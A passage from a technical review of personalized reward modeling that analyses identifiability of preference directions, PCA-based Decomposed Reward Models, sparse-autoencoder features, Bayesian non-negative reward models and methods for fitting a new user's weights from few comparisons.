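Both fits predict the same choices for all three users in every comparison, but they describe the users differently. Ana appears to have two concerns in the first fit but only one in the second. Ben's concerns are unequal in the first and equal in the second. Carla is indifferent to v₁ in the first but seems to dislike it in the second.

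RBD's penalties don't help, because they depend on Vā and Vδᵤ, which R leaves unchanged. Penalising the squared entries of both V and the weights would help a little, because only rotations and reflections preserve that penalty. With two directions, this reduces the four free numbers in R to one angle. Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem by interpreting only the population direction and each user's overall reward direction, which are the same for every R.

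They also write that removing LoRe's constraint makes the model unidentifiable, but it is not identifiable with the constraint either. Requiring the weights to sum to one removes only K of the K² free numbers, and non-negativity only limits the range of the rest. Suppose LoRe has two directions, v₁ and v₂, and every user's weight on v₁ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Replacing the directions with 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂ and 0.2v₁ + 0.8v₂ can leave every user's reward unchanged and all weights valid. But a user whose weights were 0.8 and 0.2 now has weights 1 and 0, and so appears to care about only one direction.

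### What could fix the directions

Further assumptions can select one set of directions. Some have been proven to allow only one set, given the users' exact reward vectors. Others are conventions for choosing among equally good descriptions.

**Orthogonal directions in a fixed order.** Singular value decomposition returns orthogonal directions, ordered by how much of the variation between users each explains. If these amounts all differ, the directions are unique up to sign. They match the users' real concerns only if those concerns are orthogonal and the users' weights on them are uncorrelated.

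Suppose half the users care only about (1, 0) and half only about (0.6, 0.8), which are not at right angles. Without subtracting the average, SVD returns directions proportional to (2, 1) and (1, −2). These are the directions of the sum and difference of the two concerns, so neither describes what any user wants. Shenfeld and colleagues chose axes using principal components, which is SVD after subtracting the average, and then asked GPT-4 to name them. Using principal components makes the axes reproducible for a given set of responses, but it does not prove that they are separate concerns.

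**Varimax** rotates orthogonal axes to make some squared loadings large and the rest small. If two users have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation gives all their weights the same size, about 0.71, so varimax selects the original axes. But if the weights are normally distributed with equal variances, every rotation has the same varimax score in a large population. Eldagla and colleagues propose SVD of the users' deviations followed by varimax when a reader needs individual axes. They present this as a way to choose axes and don't claim that it recovers the true ones.

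The directions can sometimes be identified if the weights are sparse, meaning that each user gives most directions zero weight. Suppose there are three linearly independent directions and each user gives at least one of them zero weight. Each user's reward vector then lies on at least one of three planes, each containing two of the directions. Each pair of planes intersects along one of the directions.

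Four users on each plane are enough to rule out any other set of planes, provided that no two of their reward vectors are parallel. A different plane can cross the original one only along a line, which contains at most one of the four users. Three other planes could therefore contain at most three of them, so any valid solution must include the original plane. The directions are then unique apart from their order, sign and length. Requiring users to lie on these planes is a strict assumption, because a user who gives even a small weight to every direction lies on none of them.

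**Non-negative weights with single-concern users.** In the example, the switch to v₁ and v₁ + v₂ gave Carla a negative weight because she cares only about v₂. A rule against negative weights would therefore exclude that switch. If Ana and Ben were the only users, the rule would allow it.

More generally, suppose each user's weights are non-negative and sum to one, and every direction has at least one user who puts all their weight on it. Then every direction is some user's reward vector, and all other users' reward vectors are weighted averages of the directions. If no direction is itself an average of the others, the directions are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all users' reward vectors. That shape and its corners are unique. But LoRe's objective does not favor the smallest shape, since a larger one can give the same predictions. An algorithm would have to search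 for the corners explicitly, and noise in a few extreme users' estimates could move them.

Non-negativity helps less when all users share one reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) give each response several non-negative factors and combine them into one reward for everyone. They argue that sparsity improves identifiability and separates the factors. But the choice probabilities depend only on the total reward, so they would be the same whether a reward of 3 came from 2 for accuracy and 1 for clarity or the reverse. The separation therefore has to come from the prior distributions and the network, not from the choices.

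Independent component analysis assumes that the weights are statistically independent, so a user's weight on one direction provides no information about their weights on the others. By its standard theorem, the directions are unique apart from order, sign and length if at most one of the weights has a normal distribution.

Suppose each user's two weights are independently +1 or −1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, for each user, one of the new weights is zero and the other is ±1.41. The new weights are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is non-zero, the other must be zero. Only the original axes give independent weights. Independent normal weights with the same variance would stay independent under every rotation, which is why the theorem excludes this case.

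Independence is a strong assumption, because users who like detailed answers may also like cautious ones. The method would then return mixtures of the two preferences. When each user has answered only a few comparisons, errors in the estimated weights can also hide the non-normal pattern that the method relies on.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Is the result unique? |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality with ordering | Orthogonal concerns, uncorrelated weights, unequal variation | Yes, up to sign |
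| Varimax | No specific model of users | A convention |
| Sparsity | Each user ignores some directions, with enough users for each combination | Yes, up to order, sign and length |
| Non-negative weights that sum to one | A single-concern user for every direction | Yes, up to order |
| Independence | Independent weights, at most one of them normal | Yes, up to order, sign and length |

Predictive accuracy gives no evidence for or against any of these assumptions, because every R predicts equally well. Once the users' reward vectors are well estimated, a developer can partly check the assumptions, for example by looking for planes or corners among the vectors. Such patterns are unlikely to be visible with only a handful of comparisons per user.

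### What the sign constraint costs

Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe and RBD on 60 planted users. Each user had positive or negative weights on a few of ten concepts, such as confidence or formatting. Claude wrote some responses to have a lot of each concept and others to have little, and the difference between the two groups' average embeddings was the concept's direction. The users made 14,400 comparisons in total, all between responses from the same pool of 1,200. They always chose the response with the higher reward, and the dataset left out pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent.

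| Directions | LoRe | RBD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 88.8% | |

With one direction, LoRe must give every user a weight of 1 on it, so everyone has the same reward. If half the users like what the other half dislike, LoRe can then do no better than chance. RBD can give one group a positive weight and the other a negative weight on the same direction. LoRe can match this with two directions, v and −v, but someone who inspects them could mistake liking and disliking the same property for two separate concerns.

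These users were also less varied than ten concepts might suggest. One signed direction can rank the responses in only two ways, v's ranking and its reverse, yet these two rankings predicted 89% of choices. Most of the disagreement was therefore between two groups with opposite preferences. The sign constraint hurts accuracy most in this case, so a more varied population would probably show a smaller gap.

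LoRe needs at most one more direction than RBD, not twice as many, to represent any finite group of users. If the users' reward vectors lie in a K-dimensional space, they fit inside a large enough simplex, the shape that extends the triangle to more dimensions. LoRe can use the simplex's K + 1 corners as its directions, so it would need at most nine to represent the same users as RBD with eight. However, the corners may lie far from any actual user, so the extra direction need not correspond to anything people care about.

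## Extracting reward directions without knowing who answered

Pooled comparisons can't support a factor model, but they show how the two responses in each pair differ. To build their Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), Luo and colleagues look for reward directions in these differences using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most.

### How Decomposed Reward Models work

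The method has five steps:

1. Run both responses in each of the roughly 550,000 comparisons through a frozen model and store their embeddings.
2. Take the embedding difference Δ of each pair, chosen minus rejected.
3. Subtract the average difference μ from every Δ, then compute the covariance matrix C, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which C·v is a multiple of v. That multiple, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along v.
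5. Keep the 50 eigenvectors with the largest variance. Use each one and its negative as a reward head, which gives 100 heads that score a response by v·φ(x,y) or −v·φ(x,y).

The negatives are necessary because an eigenvector has no preferred sign. If v measures length, PCA doesn't determine whether people want more of it or less. DRMs combine the heads for each user, giving more weight to those that fit a small sample of that user's choices. Accuracy improved as heads were added, up to about 100, then levelled off.

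### Does PCA approximate preference learning?

Luo and colleagues motivate PCA with a short derivation. They start from a single reward vector w, fitted to the centred differences with a penalty on its length:

J(w) = E[log σ(w·Δ)] − λ‖w‖².

At the maximum, the gradient is zero:

E[(1 − σ(w·Δ))·Δ] − 2λw = 0.

For small t they write 1 − σ(t) ≈ ½ + ct, where c is a constant whose value they don't give. The ½ drops out because the average Δ is zero, which leaves

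c·C·w = 2λw.

This says that w is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue 2λ/c, so fitting a reward seems to lead to PCA.

But c is negative, because 1 − σ(t) falls as t rises, with a slope of −¼ at t = 0. Setting c = −¼ gives C·w = −8λw. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances and can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0.

The same conclusion holds without the approximation. Since log σ(t) = t/2 − log(2 cosh(t/2)), and w·Δ averages zero on centred data,

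J(w) = −E[log(2 cosh(w·Δ/2))] − λ‖w‖².

Both terms are largest at w = 0. After centring, no direction gives chosen responses a higher average reward than rejected ones, so the best fit gives every response the same reward.

Fixing the length of w at 1, as Luo and colleagues also do, rules out w = 0 but doesn't rescue the argument. For small reward differences the average log-likelihood is then about

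−log 2 − ⅛·wᵀCw,

where wᵀCw is the variance along w. The best direction is the one with the least variance, which is the last principal component instead of the first.

Fitting a reward to the original, uncentred differences gives a more sensible answer. The same approximation leads to

w ≈ 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

where S is the average of ΔΔᵀ and I is the identity matrix. The fitted reward starts from the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, then scales down the directions in which pairs differ a lot. PCA throws away that average and ranks directions by how much the pairs differ.

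### What the labels contribute

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns Δ into −Δ, but it doesn't change the product that goes into the covariance:

(−Δ)(−Δ)ᵀ = ΔΔᵀ.

The matrix S is therefore the same whichever responses people chose. The covariance matrix is C = S − μμᵀ, so the choices affect it only through the average difference μ. Subtracting μμᵀ reduces the variance along μ, the average direction from rejected to chosen responses. If the choices have any effect on PCA, they make the preference that users share less prominent.

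Suppose the first coordinate of the embedding is length and the second is correctness. Each pair has one correct response, which users always choose and which is longer half the time. Every Δ is then (3, 1) or (−3, 1). The average is (0, 1), so the centred differences are (3, 0) and (−3, 0), with variance 9 for length and zero for correctness. PCA therefore returns length, which predicts these users' choices no better than chance, and misses correctness, which determines every choice. If users always chose the longer response and ignored correctness, Δ would be (3, 1) or (3, −1), and PCA would return correctness.

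Real users are less consistent, so the labels matter less. If users chose the correct response 70% of the time, the second coordinate would have mean 0.4 and variance 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If they chose at random, the variance would be 1. PCA returns the same two directions in both cases, with length first. A developer could check this on real embeddings by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses before running PCA. The heads should change little if the average difference is small compared with the spread.

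### Why the directions may still be useful

Luo and colleagues say that the link to preference learning is approximate and does not make the two methods equivalent. A sign error is worse than a rough approximation, but it undermines only their argument for the heads, which might still work for other reasons.

The 50 leading eigenvectors capture more of the variance in how responses differ than any other 50 directions. Users can only express preferences about properties on which the two responses differ, so these directions are a reasonable basis for many rewards. In the 70% example, correctness is the second principal component, so a user's choices could reveal that it matters to them. The approach fails when an important difference is small in the embedding and falls outside the leading components.

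Preferences may also have shaped the embeddings before PCA was applied. Two of the three models that Luo and colleagues used, Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM, were already reward models. Training a reward model pushes good and bad responses apart, so the directions with the most variance are likely to reflect quality. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the first principal component of Gemma-2B-RM scored 73.5%, and a reward head trained on all 550,000 comparisons scored 73.3%. For Llama3-8B-RM, the scores were 86.9% and 86.2%. PCA could find a direction that reflects quality without using the labels because the models' earlier training had used labels.

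### How much comes from adaptation

The main experiment used five criteria from RPR, each with a little over 80 test pairs: user-friendliness, storytelling, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. For each criterion, DRMs used five pairs to weight the heads. As a baseline, Luo and colleagues used the same five pairs to weight 100 random directions, drawn from a uniform or a normal distribution. Another baseline, Shared-Base, had 100 trained heads.

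| Accuracy on RPR | Gemma-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One trained head, no adaptation | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Shared-Base | 72.1% | 83.2% |
| Random heads, uniform | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| Random heads, normal | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| PCA heads | 90.0% | 93.1% |

The single head received no information about which criterion applied, so part of its deficit may come from a lack of adaptation rather than from its direction. With Gemma-2B, the PCA heads beat the single head by 18.6 points and uniform random heads beat it by 13.4, which leaves 5.2 points for the choice of directions. With Llama3-8B, random heads ranged from 2.1 points below the single head to 3.1 above it, and the PCA heads beat the random heads by 5.6 to 10.8 points. Adaptation may therefore explain most of the PCA heads' gain over the single head for Gemma-2B, but at most about a third for Llama3-8B.

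The random baseline is rather unreliable. With thousands of coordinates, normalised vectors drawn from a normal distribution should behave almost the same as those drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero. Yet their scores differ by 7.7 points on Gemma-2B and by 5.2 points in the other direction on Llama3-8B. Perhaps the uniform numbers were not centred on zero, or the result depends heavily on which 100 directions are drawn. Averaging over many sets of random heads would reveal the second problem, but the reported standard deviations would not, because they measure variation across different samples of five pairs.

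Adaptation also needs heads that make different predictions. Shared-Base used the same five pairs and gained at most 0.7 points over the single head. Its accuracy was identical to three decimal places across samples of adaptation pairs, so its heads probably made almost the same predictions.

On RewardBench, with 15 adaptation pairs for each subset, the PCA heads had a smaller lead. On Gemma-2B, they reached 81.4%, compared with about 79% for both kinds of random heads. On Llama3-8B, they reached 88.5%, compared with 85.7% and 86.8% for the two kinds of random heads.

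The best evidence for the directions comes from Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned language model, not a reward model. PCA heads scored 79.6% on RPR, the trained head 74.6% and uniform random heads 63.0%. The PCA heads improved on the trained head by 5 points, or about 7%, and on the random heads by 26%. The paper's text mistakenly gives 26% as the improvement over the trained head. High-variance directions were clearly more useful than random ones, and earlier training as a reward model can't explain that.

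These comparisons don't show that the labels helped PCA, because none of them includes PCA on randomly swapped pairs. The "users" are also subsets of a benchmark. The humour user's pairs, for example, are all labelled by humour, whereas a real person would weigh several criteria and sometimes contradict themselves.

Some individual heads scored very well. With Gemma-2B, one head ranked 96.4% of the humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for the trained head. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads using the test pairs, but that alone can't explain the result, since the best of 100 heads with chance accuracy would score only about 64%, even on so few pairs. The same head also tied for the best score on user-friendliness, at 79.8%, so its high humour score does not mean it measures only humour.

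### Sparse features instead of principal components

PCA can mix separate properties, as SVD did in the earlier example. If half the response pairs differ only along (1, 0) and half only along (0.6, 0.8), each principal component blends both directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem by assuming that only a few properties differ in any one pair. It is a neural network that reconstructs its input as a weighted sum of a few features from a longer learned list. In the example, an SAE with two features, one active per pair, must learn (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) to reconstruct every pair exactly.

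Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, applied this idea to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each dataset, their method works as follows:

1. Put the two responses in random order and subtract one text embedding from the other.
2. Train an SAE with 32 features to reconstruct these differences, with an average of four features active per pair.
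3. Have GPT-5 describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strong, and discard features whose descriptions do not match held-out pairs.
4. Fit a logistic regression to estimate how each remaining feature affects people's choices when the length difference stays the same.

The procedure does not use the choices until step 4. Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the properties on which responses in a dataset differ, from expressed preferences, the properties that predict choices. In these terms, the principal components of a DRM are measurable preferences, and the labels of the 550,000 comparisons do little to make them expressed preferences.

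The preferences that can be measured from a dataset depend heavily on where its responses came from. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, and its features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and its features include sustainability, social justice and whether an answer gives concrete steps or advice about mindset. The annotators received the same instructions, so the contrast probably comes from how the responses were generated. The components that PCA or an SAE finds in a dataset should reflect this too.

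The regression then shows which features matter. On LMArena, where visitors to a website compare models, a refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. To test whether the refusal feature, which the SAE had learned without labels, affects training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the feature was strongest, then trained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

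Across the seven datasets, the SAE features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first response won than to a random pair in which the first response lost, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.766. The SAE features' improvement over guessing was about two thirds as large as the reward model's.

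Movva and colleagues also tried PCA in place of the SAE. On average, descriptions matched held-out pairs for 19.6 of 32 SAE features, 4.9 of 32 principal components, and 12.7 of the 32 embedding coordinates with the highest variance. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because Movva and colleagues chose its size partly by this measure and tested each description only on pairs where the component was not zero. An SAE feature is zero on most pairs, but a principal component almost never is, so its description has to fit nearly all of them. The text embeddings also differ from the reward-model embeddings that Luo and colleagues used. Still, the result suggests that principal components can be useful for prediction without being properties that a person could name.

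Other methods use choices to select features from a pretrained SAE. *SparseRM* (2025) keeps the language model features that are most prominent for different preference directions and trains a single reward head on them. On a truthfulness dataset, four of the top ten features concerned judgments of correctness, such as one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on a pretrained SAE and sorts features by whether they rise or fall with human preference. In both methods, the choices determine how the reward model uses the features, but it can use only features the SAE has already learned.

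### Factors trained on the choices

The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) of Duan and colleagues learns its components from the choices. It computes the reward as

r(x,y) = θ(x,y)·Φ,

where θ holds 1,024 non-negative numbers that describe the response and Φ holds one non-negative weight for each factor. Instead of a fixed value for each factor, the network outputs the parameters of a Weibull distribution, a distribution over positive numbers, and draws the value from it. The weights in Φ are random in the same way, which lets the model represent uncertainty about them.

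Training maximises the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood minus a small penalty for moving away from priors that favour values near zero. It also updates the language model, so the labels shape the embedding, the factors and the weights, whereas PCA and SAEs work on fixed embeddings.

Trained on 40,000 comparisons with Gemma 2B, BNRM reached 74.2% held-out accuracy, compared with 68.8% for a standard Bradley–Terry reward model. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.5%. BNRM also relied less on length. On test pairs in which the rejected response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

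The penalty may contribute little to these gains. With a tenth of the usual penalty, RewardBench accuracy was 72.7%, no lower than before, although the average over all the tests was lower. The restriction to non-negative factors or the random sampling could account for most of the gains.

The theorem that Duan and colleagues cite doesn't guarantee that BNRM's decomposition is unique. They say the decomposition is mathematically guaranteed to be unique up to the order and scale of the factors, although the choices depend only on the total reward. The theorem is about splitting a non-negative matrix into two non-negative matrices, and one of its conditions is that the weight matrix has a row in which only one factor has a non-zero weight. BNRM has only one reward, so its weight matrix has only one row. That row would meet the condition only if a single factor received all the weight, which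 would leave nothing to decompose. A preference for sparse factors doesn't solve this problem.

They also looked for seven families of factors, such as safety refusals and step-by-step guidance, in five training runs that included a different model and a different dataset. Only four of the seven appeared in every run.

### Reasons named by a language model

The labels have the most direct influence when a language model reads each choice and explains it. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena. They removed ties, conversations in other languages and those with more than one turn, which left 18,319 comparisons. The rest of the procedure is:

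1. Show GPT-4o the question, both answers and the user's choice, and ask for likely reasons, each phrased as wanting more of something. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons.
2. Have GPT-4o merge similar reasons, a batch at a time, which reduced them to 230 categories.
3. Keep the categories that appear in at least 1% of comparisons, which left 21.

The most common reasons were clarity (48% of comparisons), thoroughness (39%), and accuracy (29%). Conciseness appeared in 15%. Because every reason is a preference for more of some quality, thoroughness and conciseness became separate categories, much as LoRe needs separate directions for v and −v.

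According to the abstract, the 21 categories capture over 89% of "preference variation across individuals". The figure is actually the share of GPT-4o's reasons that fall into the categories. Even that share is hard to interpret, because the paper's counts add up to 2,752 of the 4,469 distinct reasons, or 62%. The 89% may count a reason each time it occurs. Neither figure measures variation between people, since the method never compares one user's choices with another's. The categories also have no vectors attached and can overlap, as clarity and comprehension probably do, so they are not a basis in the mathematical sense.

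Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to explain choices from the same dataset. Each person saw 20 pairs, with the preferred response marked, and could select several reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8% of the time. This shows the reasons are plausible, but the raters were explaining someone else's choice and, like GPT-4o, already knew which response was preferred. A good control would be to tell GPT-4o that the user chose the other response. If it gave equally convincing reasons for the wrong choice, its explanations would be weak evidence of why people chose as they did.

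As a more practical test, Vodrahalli and colleagues fine-tuned two language models with DPO on the comparisons in each category. Training on conciseness shortened responses by 60%. Of the 42 combinations of model and category, 14 improved significantly on the target property and 3 got significantly worse, including one model trained on clarity, the most common category. The paper reports that roughly 40% improved, but that figure seems to include the three that got worse.

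Movva and colleagues compared their SAE with Inverse Constitutional AI, which has a language model propose reasons for individual choices. They took the ten leading features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 SAE features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 proposed reasons. With both sets in the same regression, 34 SAE features and 21 reasons were significant, so each method found something the other missed. The language model's reasons were broader, such as answering a question directly, and did not include LMArena users' dislike of refusals.

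### Concerns that divide users

The methods use the choices at different stages:

| Method | Components | What the choices determine |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed Reward Models | Principal components of embedding differences | Almost nothing until a user's weights are set |
| SAE on embedding differences | Sparse features that GPT-5 describes | Which features predict choices, and in which direction |
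| *SparseRM* | Features of an existing SAE | Which features to keep |
| BNRM | Non-negative factors | The factors and their weights |
| Canonical basis | Categories of reasons | The reasons that GPT-4o gives |

Using the choices early can be a disadvantage when users disagree. If half the users like jokes and the other half dislike them equally strongly, their preferences cancel in the pooled choices, so representing humour would not help a reward model predict those choices. BNRM's prior would push the weight of a humour factor towards zero, and the logistic regression of Movva and colleagues would give humour a coefficient near zero.

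PCA and an SAE can still find a humour direction in these data, because some responses contain jokes and others don't. Methods that ignore the labels can therefore find concerns that cancel out in the pooled choices. GPT-4o might also identify humour, by listing it as a reason when the joke wins and listing seriousness when the joke loses. With any of these methods, the sign and size of a user's weight on humour must still be estimated from that user's own choices.

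## Finding the weights of a new user

Once the directions are fixed, fitting a new user only requires estimating a short list of weights. But if the user has answered only five questions, there can still be more weights than answers. MiCRo trains a router to find the weights, while the simplest method requires no training.

### Weighting heads by their loss

Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe), which Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, starts with a set of reward heads and gives head k the weight

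wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lⱼ),

where Lₖ is the head's total loss on the user's answers. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. The loss is the number of choices a head gets wrong, so each mistake divides its weight by 2.7 relative to a head that made no mistake.

Luo and colleagues use the same formula for DRMs, but their loss is the average of −log σ(v·Δ) over the user's answers. Suppose three heads have losses of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.90. The exponentials of the negative losses are 0.64, 0.52 and 0.41, so the weights are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. Ignoring the answers would give each head 0.33, which is not very different. More answers don't make the weights more uneven if the average losses stay the same. Summing the losses instead would give weights of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 after five answers, and 0.95, 0.05 and almost zero after 15.

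A temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are by replacing Lₖ with Lₖ/τ. Averaging over n answers instead of summing is the same as setting τ to n. Neither paper's formula includes a further temperature. Lee and colleagues tested values from 0.01 to 10 and kept τ = 1, which leaves their formula unchanged. On subsets of RewardBench, accuracy at τ = 1 rose from 92.7% with one answer to 93.7% with 20. Over the same range, it rose from 92.4% to 92.9% at τ = 10 and stayed at 92.9% at τ = 0.01, where nearly all the weight goes to one head.

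They also compared counting mistakes with summing the log loss. On prompts that a model should decline to answer, ten labelled pairs gave 71.3% accuracy when counting mistakes and 62.3% when summing the log loss. The log loss has no upper limit, so one unusual answer can leave a good head with almost no weight. Averaging makes this less likely in DRMs.

### Why DRMs work with nearly equal weights

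Nearly equal weights would be a serious problem for DRMs if their heads did not come in opposite pairs. Since log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, the losses of v and −v differ by exactly m, the average of v·Δ over the user's answers. If the two heads have weights k₊ and k₋, the net weight on v is

k₊ − k₋ = (k₊ + k₋)·tanh(m/2).

Equal weights on v and −v cancel, and the remaining weight comes from the user's choices. If m is 0.4, for example, v gets 60% of the pair's weight and −v gets 40%, so the net weight on v is 20%. A small net weight doesn't reduce accuracy, because multiplying a whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which response scores higher.

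When reward differences are small, the net weights are roughly proportional to m. The personal reward vector then points roughly along the user's average embedding difference (chosen minus rejected), restricted to the 50 principal components.

Part of the PCA heads' lead over random heads in the earlier comparison may also come from pairing each PCA head with its negative, rather than from the principal components. If the 100 random heads had no matching negatives, they did not cancel out in the equal-weight average, which then added an arbitrary direction to every user's reward.

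For heads without negatives, summing the log losses has a different drawback. The rule is then the same as step 2 of EM with equal shares, so it treats the user as belonging to exactly one head. After enough answers, someone who cares 60% about detail and 40% about brevity will probably get nearly all their weight on detail.

### Fitting the weights with a penalty

Logistic regression can keep both concerns. Write sᵢ for the K numbers that give each direction's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one in answer i. In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues keep the directions fixed and choose the weights a that maximise

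Σᵢ log σ(sᵢ·a) − (β/2)‖a‖².

Without the penalty, five answers can't determine eight weights. The weights can change in at least three independent directions without changing any of the five predictions. If the five sᵢ are linearly independent, some choice of weights fits every answer, so no finite solution exists, as with a response that wins every comparison. The penalty selects a solution, but that solution depends on the values toward which the penalty pulls the weights.

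Suppose the two directions score detail and humour, and the average user has weights of 1 and 0.5. A new user has made one comparison, choosing a response that scores 1 lower on detail and 1 higher on humour than the one they rejected, so s is (−1, 1).

| Penalty | Weight on detail | Weight on humour |
|---|---|---|
| None | No finite solution | No finite solution |
| Towards zero, β = 1 | −0.34 | 0.34 |
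| Towards the average user, β = 1 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Towards the average user, β = 10 | 0.94 | 0.56 |

If the user's weights are shrunk towards zero, a single choice can lead to the estimate that the user dislikes detail, which is probably wrong when most people like it. Shrinking towards the average replaces the penalty ‖a‖² with ‖a − ā‖², and the same choice then implies only that this user likes humour more than most people do. Before the user makes any choices, shrinking towards zero scores all responses equally, while shrinking towards the average gives the user the population's reward.

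RBD already shrinks each user towards the population. For a new user, Eldagla and colleagues' method fits only the deviation δ. PReF's penalty, unlike RBD's, depends on which of the equivalent sets of directions is used. For example, doubling a direction and halving everyone's weights on it lowers the penalty for using that direction to fit a new user. The ambiguity in the directions, which was harmless for prediction, can therefore affect people who have answered only a few questions.

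The stronger the penalty, the more answers a new user must give before they outweigh the population's influence on the estimate. An answer whose s has length 1 adds at most ¼ to the curvature of the log-likelihood along s, while the penalty contributes β. Matching the penalty therefore takes at least four such answers when β = 1, and at least 40 when β = 10.

Starting from the average works poorly for users far from it. If 70% of users have reward vector w and 30% have −w, the average is 0.4w, so every user in the minority starts with a reward that ranks responses in the reverse of their preferred order. A prior over the two types would work better here, since three answers are usually enough to tell the types apart when preferences are as strong as in the earlier example.

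### Choosing the next question

A well-chosen question can replace several random ones. PReF picks the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain, given the answers so far. It measures this with

√(s·H⁻¹·s), where H = Σᵢ σ′(sᵢ·a)·sᵢsᵢᵀ + βI.

Here, s describes the candidate pair, a is the current estimate, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. H grows along the directions that earlier questions have covered.

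With β = 1, a user whose only answer had s = (2, 0) gets fitted weights of (0.52, 0), and H has 1.77 and 1 on its diagonal. Another question with s = (2, 0) has an uncertainty of 1.50, while one with s = (0, 2) has an uncertainty of 2, so PReF would ask about the second direction.

If the length of s is fixed, the most uncertain s lies along the eigenvector of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. Shenfeld and colleagues steer a language model to write one response whose scores equal half this vector and another whose scores equal minus half of it, rather than searching a list of existing pairs. The user then compares the two responses, which are meant to differ in the way that most improves the estimate, although the model may not hit either target exactly.

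The measure s·H⁻¹·s captures uncertainty about the reward difference, not about which response the user will choose. If the estimated difference is 6 ± 2, the user will almost certainly pick the favoured response, so the answer will add little information about the user's weights. Multiplying s·H⁻¹·s by σ′(s·a) for the candidate pair would correct for this.

Lee and colleagues found smaller benefits from selecting questions for HyRe. With a single labelled pair, both of the selection rules they tested scored about a point lower than random selection on RewardBench. With five pairs, the better of the two rules scored 87.1% and random selection scored 87.0%. With 40 pairs, the better rule scored 89.8% and random selection scored 88.8%.

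### How many answers help

HyRe's results on RewardBench show how accuracy changes with the number of labelled pairs from each subset:

| Weights | 2-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Equal weights on 100 heads | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| After 1 pair | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| After 5 pairs | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| After 10 pairs | 89.7% | 95.0% |
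| Best weights, chosen on the test data | 93.1% | 97.2% |

For the smaller model, most of the improvement from five pairs only offset the drop caused by splitting one head into 100. The score was 0.1 points above the original after five pairs and 1.3 points above it after ten. The last row shows that much better weights existed, but ten pairs were not enough to find them.

The "users" in this experiment are subsets of a benchmark, such as maths problems or requests a model should refuse. A few labels can show which kind of task a subset contains, which is easier to learn than one person's tastes. The heads also limit how much reweighting can improve accuracy. On the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, adapting the weights raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while fine-tuning a model on harmlessness data reached 73.3%.

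Luo and colleagues also tested DRMs on benchmark attributes. Results were unstable with three pairs, and using fewer heads sometimes helped. On RewardBench, accuracy levelled off at about 15 pairs per subset.

For PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues report that five answers from a new simulated user were enough to beat a standard reward model, and that 10 to 20 were enough to estimate the weights. They also tested real users, who preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it doesn't show whether the responses matched personal tastes or made changes that most users would have liked. Having each user compare responses written for them with responses written for somebody else would help separate the two. Success with simulated users doesn't guarantee success with real ones, since few-shot adaptation failed on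 Community Alignment.

### An encoder in place of a fit

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate a user's preferences. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an encoder maps a user's comparisons to a normal distribution over a latent vector z, with a mean μ and a variance for each coordinate. A decoder network then computes the reward r(x,y,z) from the prompt, the response and z. For a new user, the encoder runs once and no parameters need to be fitted.

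Training maximises, on average over users,

E[log σ(r(x,A,z) − r(x,B,z))] − κ·KL(q(z | answers) ‖ N(0, I)),

where A is the chosen response and q is the encoder's distribution. The KL term measures how far q is from a standard normal distribution, which plays the role of the prior. For each coordinate, with variance v, it is

½(μ² + v − 1 − log v).

This term is zero only when μ is 0 and v is 1. A coordinate with μ = 1 and v = 0.25 contributes 0.82κ. The term serves the same purpose as the penalty in logistic regression.

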